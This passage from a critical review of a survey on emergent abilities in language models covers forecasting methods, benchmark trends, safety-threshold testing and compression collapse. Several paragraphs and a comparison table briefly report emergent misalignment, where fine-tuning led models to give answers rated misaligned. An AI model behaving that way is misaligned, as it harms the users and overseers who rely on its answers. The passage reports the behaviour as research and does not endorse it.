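E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the pre-training loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other three letters are constants fitted to the data. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

To test the method, they fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared its forecasts with the thresholds seen in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. They also left out later checkpoints to measure how far in advance the method could predict emergence. On MMLU, it worked with up to 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K word problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

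A margin of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast when LLaMA 2 would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of them. They put the threshold at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would require about 325 billion parameters, more than four times the size, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

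The method's range is short compared with the steps developers have taken, such as the last step in the GPT-3 family, which multiplied compute by about 14. The method also requires training examples of the ability, which may be hard to obtain or unsafe to collect if the ability is dangerous. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may not work for an ability that combines many skills, as an agent's work often does. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that more pre-training would have caused.

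They did find a practical use that doesn't require predicting as far ahead. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, they correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA, which was trained on different data, would reach the MMLU threshold at a higher loss than the first. A developer could compare datasets this way before paying for a large training run.

### Proxy tasks and past results

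Proxy tasks are another option when the target task gives no signal. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that used this approach with tests including reading comprehension, logical inference and Chinese idioms. The survey reports that early results on these tests reliably predicted later abilities, but gives no error figures or range. The method depends on the proxy and target tasks continuing to improve together, so a new training method that helped with only one would make its predictions unreliable.

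In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues forecast scores from the results of other models. They collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, covering six model families and 313 tasks, and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, number of parameters, task and number of examples in the prompt. On randomly held-out results, its typical error was below 5 percentage points, and it explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in scores.

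The network did almost as well on emergent tasks (94 per cent) as on others (95). One of the tasks it predicted best was a form of modified arithmetic known for sudden jumps in performance. Ye and colleagues suggest that it had learned about the jump from other model families, or from the same model tested with a different number of examples. This counts against the idea that jumps are inherently unpredictable, but the network could learn when an ability appears only after someone had built a model with that ability.

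Holding results out at random makes prediction easier, because the network may have been trained on the same model's scores with one and three examples when it predicts the score with two. When Ye and colleagues held out whole combinations of model families and tasks, the share of variation explained fell to 86 per cent. Larger models' scores were also harder to predict. Part of that 86 per cent comes from learning which tasks are easy, which a network can do without being able to predict a jump.

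Other forecasting methods use different information. Slice-and-Sandwich separates easy questions from hard ones, Gu and colleagues' threshold law predicts which facts a model can learn, and *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* tracks how tokens move through a mixture-of-experts model.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined where predictability is lost in the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into accuracy. They used multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right option, converts this to a probability, rescales it over the listed options, and checks whether the right option comes out highest.

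For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation for the first quantity was above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of questions. After rescaling, this was true of only 40 per cent, and the final step to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The Brier score did not restore the correlation because it also depends on the rescaled probabilities.

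The wrong options make accuracy harder to predict. Suppose three models of increasing size give the right option probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and give the only wrong option 0.08, 0.25 and 0.20. The right option's probability rises steadily, but only the first and third models answer correctly. To predict accuracy on this question, a forecaster would have to predict both probabilities. Pre-training loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next.

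A Brier score can change gradually and still be only loosely related to compute. This complicates the earlier argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that a continuous metric makes performance smooth and predictable.

The pessimistic conclusion applies more to single questions than to whole benchmarks. If the probabilities of the wrong options fluctuate in different directions on different questions, the fluctuations partly cancel in the average. This helps explain how Chen and colleagues could forecast benchmark scores to within 10 per cent. A result can also be predictable despite a low correlation. If every model answers a question correctly, accuracy on it cannot rise with compute, but the next model's answer is easy to predict.

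### How recent trends held up

Averaging across benchmarks has a similar effect. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so growth at that rate would give about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

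The forecast benefits from hindsight, because Epoch estimated the rate from data up to December 2025. Growth before April 2024 was only about half as fast, and a forecast using that slower rate would have been about 159.

The index gives little information about any one ability. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported a best score of about 0.5 per cent for AI systems. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation, using its standard software, reported a score of 62.7 per cent for that model. A forecaster could not have predicted a rise of that size in six months from the steady growth of the index.

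The models differed in much more than size, so the rise is not good evidence of emergence in the scale sense. It does show that a score near zero gives little assurance that the next model will also score low. Human forecasters have also had trouble predicting progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating it.

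A test can also be too easy. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

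Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so METR could no longer tell whether the trend was continuing, speeding up or slowing down. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days, a set of tasks eight times longer would let METR keep measuring them for only about nine more months.

### Capability thresholds and what testers can bring out

Since forecasts are this limited, developers also test finished models and use the results to choose safeguards. Their safety frameworks define levels of dangerous ability and the protections required at each. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a High and a Critical level for cyber abilities. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI first applied the High level to a model in February 2026, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. Axios reported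 in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cyber abilities.

A framework of this kind requires testers to find an ability before the model's users do, but not to know why it appeared or whether it appeared suddenly. If a model passes a test, it can do the task, but if it fails, the testers may only have used the wrong prompt, tools or training. OpenAI seems to have allowed for this. In August 2026, before it assigned Astra to the Critical level, it said it could not rule that level out and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls.

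The software around a model can greatly affect its test score. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. A tester who had only the first result would have underestimated what the model could do.

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Models that performed at chance with an ordinary prompt did much better after training on the task. If a developer releases a model's parameters, outsiders can fine-tune it too, so testing with prompts alone is not enough.

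Whether a test reveals an ability also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model can carry out a harmful task once in 1,600 attempts, the lowest rate in the HumanEval example. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 6 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who makes 5,000 and has a program to recognise success has a 96 per cent chance. A threshold test therefore has to allow for the attempts, tools and training available to the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

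## What the taxonomy leaves out and where its categories overlap

The taxonomy has no row for the prompt, the number of attempts or the software around a model, though these can each determine whether a test detects an ability. Some of its existing rows also group unlike things together, while others separate things that are closely related.

### Problems with the existing rows

Three of the four origins (scale, loss and task difficulty) are offered as explanations of a jump in performance, whereas the fourth, a metric artefact, means that the model's ability didn't jump. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the metric produced LaMDA's jumps on some BIG-bench tasks, there was no sudden ability on those tasks for scale or loss to explain. Berti and colleagues partly acknowledge that the categories overlap. They list sensitivity to the choice of metric and variation across tasks as limitations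 in the row on scale, but metrics and tasks also have their own rows in the same group.

The meaning of "emergent" also changes between rows. In the row on scale, an ability must be missing from smaller models. The row on harmful outcomes summarises a part of the survey that drops model size from the definition. A reader who applied the first meaning to this row would wrongly conclude that small models are safe from emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The looser meaning is common elsewhere. *Large Language Models and Emergence* cites studies that call numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning emergent only because nobody explicitly trained models for them.

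The revised survey describes another example. Dong and colleagues used models' activations from before the models began answering to predict, with some accuracy, how long an answer would be, how many reasoning steps it would contain and which multiple-choice option the model would choose. This worked in models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters and improved only weakly with size. The taxonomy would place this finding among the manifestations, alongside abilities that supposedly need a large model, without distinguishing it from them.

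The taxonomy also doesn't connect origins to manifestations. It lists four of each, but readers can't tell which of the sixteen possible pairs have evidence. A 2025 study by Xinyi Wang and colleagues, which the revised survey also describes, suggests that the pairing matters. They used Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public training text. For each task, they collected pairs of related phrases from questions and answers and counted how often each pair occurred together in the training text. They then measured how closely these counts matched the models' output probabilities.

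On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the correlation with the training text grew with model size and exceeded 0.35 in the largest model. On translation and the GSM8K word problems, it weakened as models grew. Larger models seem to rely more on memory for trivia and less on it for the other tasks. The evidence is stronger for trivia, because a weaker correlation does not show what the models were doing instead. Still, a single row for "scale" in the taxonomy leaves out the possibility that scale may help different tasks in different ways.

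The taxonomy also doesn't distinguish strong evidence from weak. In a separate overview, Berti and colleagues list 42 papers on in-context learning and only one each on task complexity, quantisation and the internal representation of sums. More papers don't necessarily mean better evidence, but a reader should know when a row depends on a single study.

A more serious problem is in the row on training dynamics, which links emergence to a drop in pre-training loss and interprets the drop as a shift from memorisation to generalisation. Du and colleagues found the link to loss in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues found the shift from memorisation in small networks that learned modular addition. Neither study showed that language models stop memorising and start generalising when their loss crosses a threshold.

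Berti and colleagues correct some of this in the column on limitations, where they call the evidence on loss largely correlational and say it is unclear whether and how symbolic abilities develop. For AI safety, however, the limitation they give is that some countries are not focusing on it. That is a complaint about policy and doesn't address how well the safeguards work.

### Subjects without a row

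Berti and colleagues name five conditions for emergence in their abstract: scaling, task complexity, pre-training loss, quantisation and prompting. Prompting is the only one without a row in the taxonomy, although they discuss it at length in the text. The taxonomy mentions prompts mainly to note that in-context learning is sensitive to them.

This is a large gap, because a change in how people use a model can affect its performance as much as a change in the model itself. For example, DeepSeek v3.1's score on long multiplication tripled when it reasoned before answering. The best prompt also depends on the task. Xinyi Wang and colleagues found that prompts closer to the training text improved results on TriviaQA, while prompts further from it improved results on GSM8K.

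The taxonomy covers the composition of the training data only in a brief reference to "data curation". Gu and colleagues made knowledge of biographies appear suddenly by raising their share of the training text, without changing the model's size. The effect depended on mixing the biographies with other text, since models trained only on such dense factual text improve smoothly. Below the share at which the knowledge appeared, the training needed grew exponentially with 1/r, where r is the share of biographies. If going from a half to a third doubled the training needed, going from a half to a tenth would multiply it by 256, so in practice the model would never learn the biographies.

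The taxonomy also treats emergence as permanent. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning can appear and then fade as training continues, and Elhady and colleagues destroyed much of it by switching a model's training text to Basque. An ability can also break down in a finished model as problems get harder. *Logical Phase Transitions* reports that performance on logic problems stays stable up to a critical depth of reasoning and then collapses. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall gradually. A model that got each step right 98 per cent of the time would be 82 per cent accurate at 10 steps, 67 at 20 and 45 at 40. The row on task complexity concerns how difficulty interacts with model size, so it has no obvious place for such a limit.

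The taxonomy also has no row for models that handle images or sound. The revised survey excludes them, along with models of proteins. This reasonably keeps the survey manageable, but several explanations of emergence depend on experiments with images, including the artificial jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues created and the labelled characters that Chan and colleagues used to study in-context learning. A taxonomy limited to text can't show whether an explanation holds for other kinds of data.

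### Compression

Compression has a row among the strategies, but it covers only quantisation. That placement suits an engineer who wants to fit a model on a smaller computer. It is less suitable for explaining emergence, because compression can remove an ability without any change in training.

According to the revised survey, Peiyu Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 how storing weights with fewer bits affects the abilities of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used 16, 8, 4 or 2 bits per weight and tested in-context learning, chain-of-thought reasoning and instruction following. The models lost little at 8 bits and kept most of their abilities at 4. At 2 bits, their accuracy often fell to near chance.

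The last step, from four bits to two, is so damaging because it reduces the number of available values from 16 to four. If the values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, the largest rounding error rises from 0.07 to 0.33. Practical methods choose the values more cleverly, but two bits still allow only four. Liu and colleagues found that models were most sensitive to rounding in their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Fine-tuning a small number of added parameters after compression recovered part of the lost performance.

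Ma and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 to other kinds of compression. They compared about 40 methods on LLaMA 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 and found that performance declined slowly up to a certain point and then collapsed. The revised survey gives these collapse points:

| Method | What it does | Where performance collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured pruning | Sets individual weights to zero | 55–65% of weights removed |
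| Structured pruning | Removes whole units or layers | 30–45% removed |
| Quantisation | Stores each weight with fewer bits | Below 3 bits |
| Low-rank decomposition | Replaces a large matrix with the product of smaller ones | 20–30% compression |

Ma and colleagues attribute the slow decline to each type of compression using up a different kind of redundancy, so that combining methods adds their errors without moving the collapse points. Going from 16 bits to 3 leaves 19 per cent of the original size. Also removing half the weights leaves about 9 per cent, ignoring the memory needed to record which weights remain. They report compressing a model to roughly 10 per cent of its size with almost no loss.

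Other researchers dispute that the methods are independent. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) offers a proof that low-rank decomposition and quantisation interact, and reports experiments in which combining them significantly damaged performance. It also proposes a way to reduce the damage, so the two methods may still be usable together.

The effect of model size is uncertain too. Ma and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model kept 90 per cent of its MMLU accuracy at 2 bits, while models below 10 billion lost at least a quarter of theirs. They suggest that larger models have more redundancy. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) argues instead that compression harms larger models more. Liu and colleagues also reported near-chance scores at 2 bits, far below the 70-billion-parameter model's result. Better compression methods probably explain the difference. If so,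 the collapse point depends partly on the method.

Newer results leave the exact limit open. *An empirical study of Qwen3 quantization* (2026) again found competitive performance at moderate precision and notable losses at very low precision. However, Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* reports that developers converted an existing 27-billion-parameter model to weights with only two or three possible values while preserving its behaviour. If independent tests confirm this, 3 bits is not a general limit.

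A collapse under compression is weak evidence that the ability first appeared suddenly, because an ability that developed gradually could still fail all at once. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (Pesce, He and Caldarelli, 2026) describes a similarly sharp failure in deep neural networks generally, so the pattern may have little to do with language abilities.

The choice of measure can exaggerate a collapse as well as a jump. Perplexity rises exponentially with the loss, so if compression raises the loss in equal steps from 2 to 3, 4 and 5, perplexity goes from 7 to 20, 55 and 148. *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026) proposes testing particular abilities as well as perplexity. That would be especially useful if *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) is right about the order, because losing the most fragile ability would warn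 that the others were at risk.

Ma and colleagues also draw a conclusion about emergence by comparing two models that take up about the same amount of memory. Their compressed LLaMA 2, originally 7 billion parameters, scored 55 per cent on the ARC Challenge science questions, while LLaMA 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 45 per cent. They suggest that the compressed model kept features that a small model never learns. The comparison is not a clean test of this, because the models had different training data and the smaller one did not start out small. Meta made it by pruning an 8-billion-parameter model and training it on the outputs of larger ones.

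### Models of undisclosed size

The row on scale has become hard to apply to the models people most want to know about, because the leading American developers now generally don't publish the size or training compute of their newest models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data from its 2023 technical report on the model, citing competition and safety.

Testing whether an ability is emergent in the scale sense requires several models that differ in little besides size. A series of product names doesn't establish that the models meet this condition. Outsiders can estimate compute from hardware and training time, but an estimate that could be off by a factor of three can't locate a threshold between two models whose compute differs by a factor of two.

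Models with published weights are easier to study because anyone can count the parameters, but their training compute is still unknown unless the developer also reports the amount of training data, as Meta did for Llama 3. Judging whether an ability is emergent in the implicit sense, meaning that it arose without direct training, requires knowing what the developer trained the model to do, which developers seldom disclose in full. Outsiders can measure what the newest models can do, but they usually can't establish that an ability is emergent in either sense.

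### Other ways of sorting

Wei and colleagues sorted abilities by how researchers bring them out, separating tasks done with examples in the prompt from special methods of prompting or training. Their scheme has a place for prompting, which the taxonomy lacks, but its entries can go out of date. Chain of thought belonged on the list while it helped only large models, but models with 1.5 billion parameters have since learned to use it well.

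The BIG-bench authors sorted tasks by the shape of the scaling curve, using linearity and breakthroughness. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* develops this approach by fitting an S-shaped curve to each of 12 capabilities. The curve has two main parameters, the threshold where performance rises and the sharpness of the rise. In the usual form of such a curve,

score = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(x − T)))

where x is the quantity being varied, T is the threshold and γ is the sharpness. As x goes from one unit below the threshold to one unit above it, the score rises from 27 to 73 per cent if γ is 1, and from under 1 to over 99 per cent if γ is 5.

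Separating the two parameters is useful because they may have different causes. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* attributes the threshold mainly to the complexity of the data and the sharpness mainly to training dynamics. It also reports that the S-shaped curve held up in 47 of 48 comparisons. This is weaker support for phase transitions than it seems, because any score that starts near chance and levels off near 100 per cent looks roughly S-shaped even if it rises slowly.

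Krakauer and colleagues look for five conditions inside the model, such as compressed representations. One ability can meet several of these conditions, so they work better as a checklist than as categories.

In the revised survey, Berti and colleagues instead use a table to record the trigger, the internal mechanism, whether the onset was a phase transition, and the remedy for each study of emergent misalignment. This makes it easier to see how a cause, a behaviour and a remedy are connected. They write "not examined" where a study did not look for a phase transition, so readers don't mistake missing evidence for a negative result. The table covers only six studies of one kind of harm, but its columns could be adapted to useful abilities.

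### Three cases compared

The following table uses similar columns for three of the best-studied cases. The control variable is whatever the researchers changed when the ability or behaviour appeared.

| Case | Control variable | Measure | Abruptness | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Parameters and compute, with similar training data | Exact match | 8% to 80% between the two largest models; a bend remains after allowing for answer length | None shown in GPT-3; probes found running totals in a later model |
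| Reasoning after reinforcement learning in R1-Zero | Training steps, with model size fixed | Share of final answers that are correct | Mostly gradual, with a clear jump after DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length | Unclear; other models mostly became more likely to produce solutions already within the base model's reach |
| Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and smaller models | Content of the fine-tuning data | Share of answers that another model rates as misaligned | Steady rise in one experiment, sudden internal change in another | An internal direction that researchers can strengthen or suppress |

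Of the three cases, only addition is a clear example of emergence with scale, because it was almost absent from the smaller models. Misalignment also tended to grow with model size, but even a model with 0.5 billion parameters showed it, and R1-Zero's size never changed. The same addition results could support the taxonomy's rows on scale, metric artefacts and symbolic abstraction, and a reader would not know that these rows share a case.

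In these cases, a steeper curve also doesn't mean that the mechanism is better understood. Addition has the steepest curve, but nobody has shown how GPT-3 did it. Researchers can control misalignment through an internal direction, although misalignment does not always appear suddenly. Using abruptness to judge how deeply the model changed would therefore rank these cases in the wrong order.

The control variable also suggests what to test next. For addition, researchers would train models with between 13 and 175 billion parameters. For reasoning, they would save more checkpoints and keep the answer limit constant. For misalignment, they would vary the share and type of bad examples. The column on measures also gives a reason for caution about misalignment. Betley and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100, so a gradual decline in scores could produce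 a sudden rise in the count.

These three cases are unusually easy to sort. In-context learning depends on data, architecture and training time, so it would need several rows. For most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, the last column would be empty. The comparison also leaves out benefits, harms and remedies.

The taxonomy does cover those subjects alongside its four explanations. It shows a newcomer that claims about scale compete with other explanations, that useful and harmful abilities may develop together, and that forecasting and safety work address the same uncertainty. That breadth is more useful than a detailed comparison of three cases for choosing what to read or which risks to consider.
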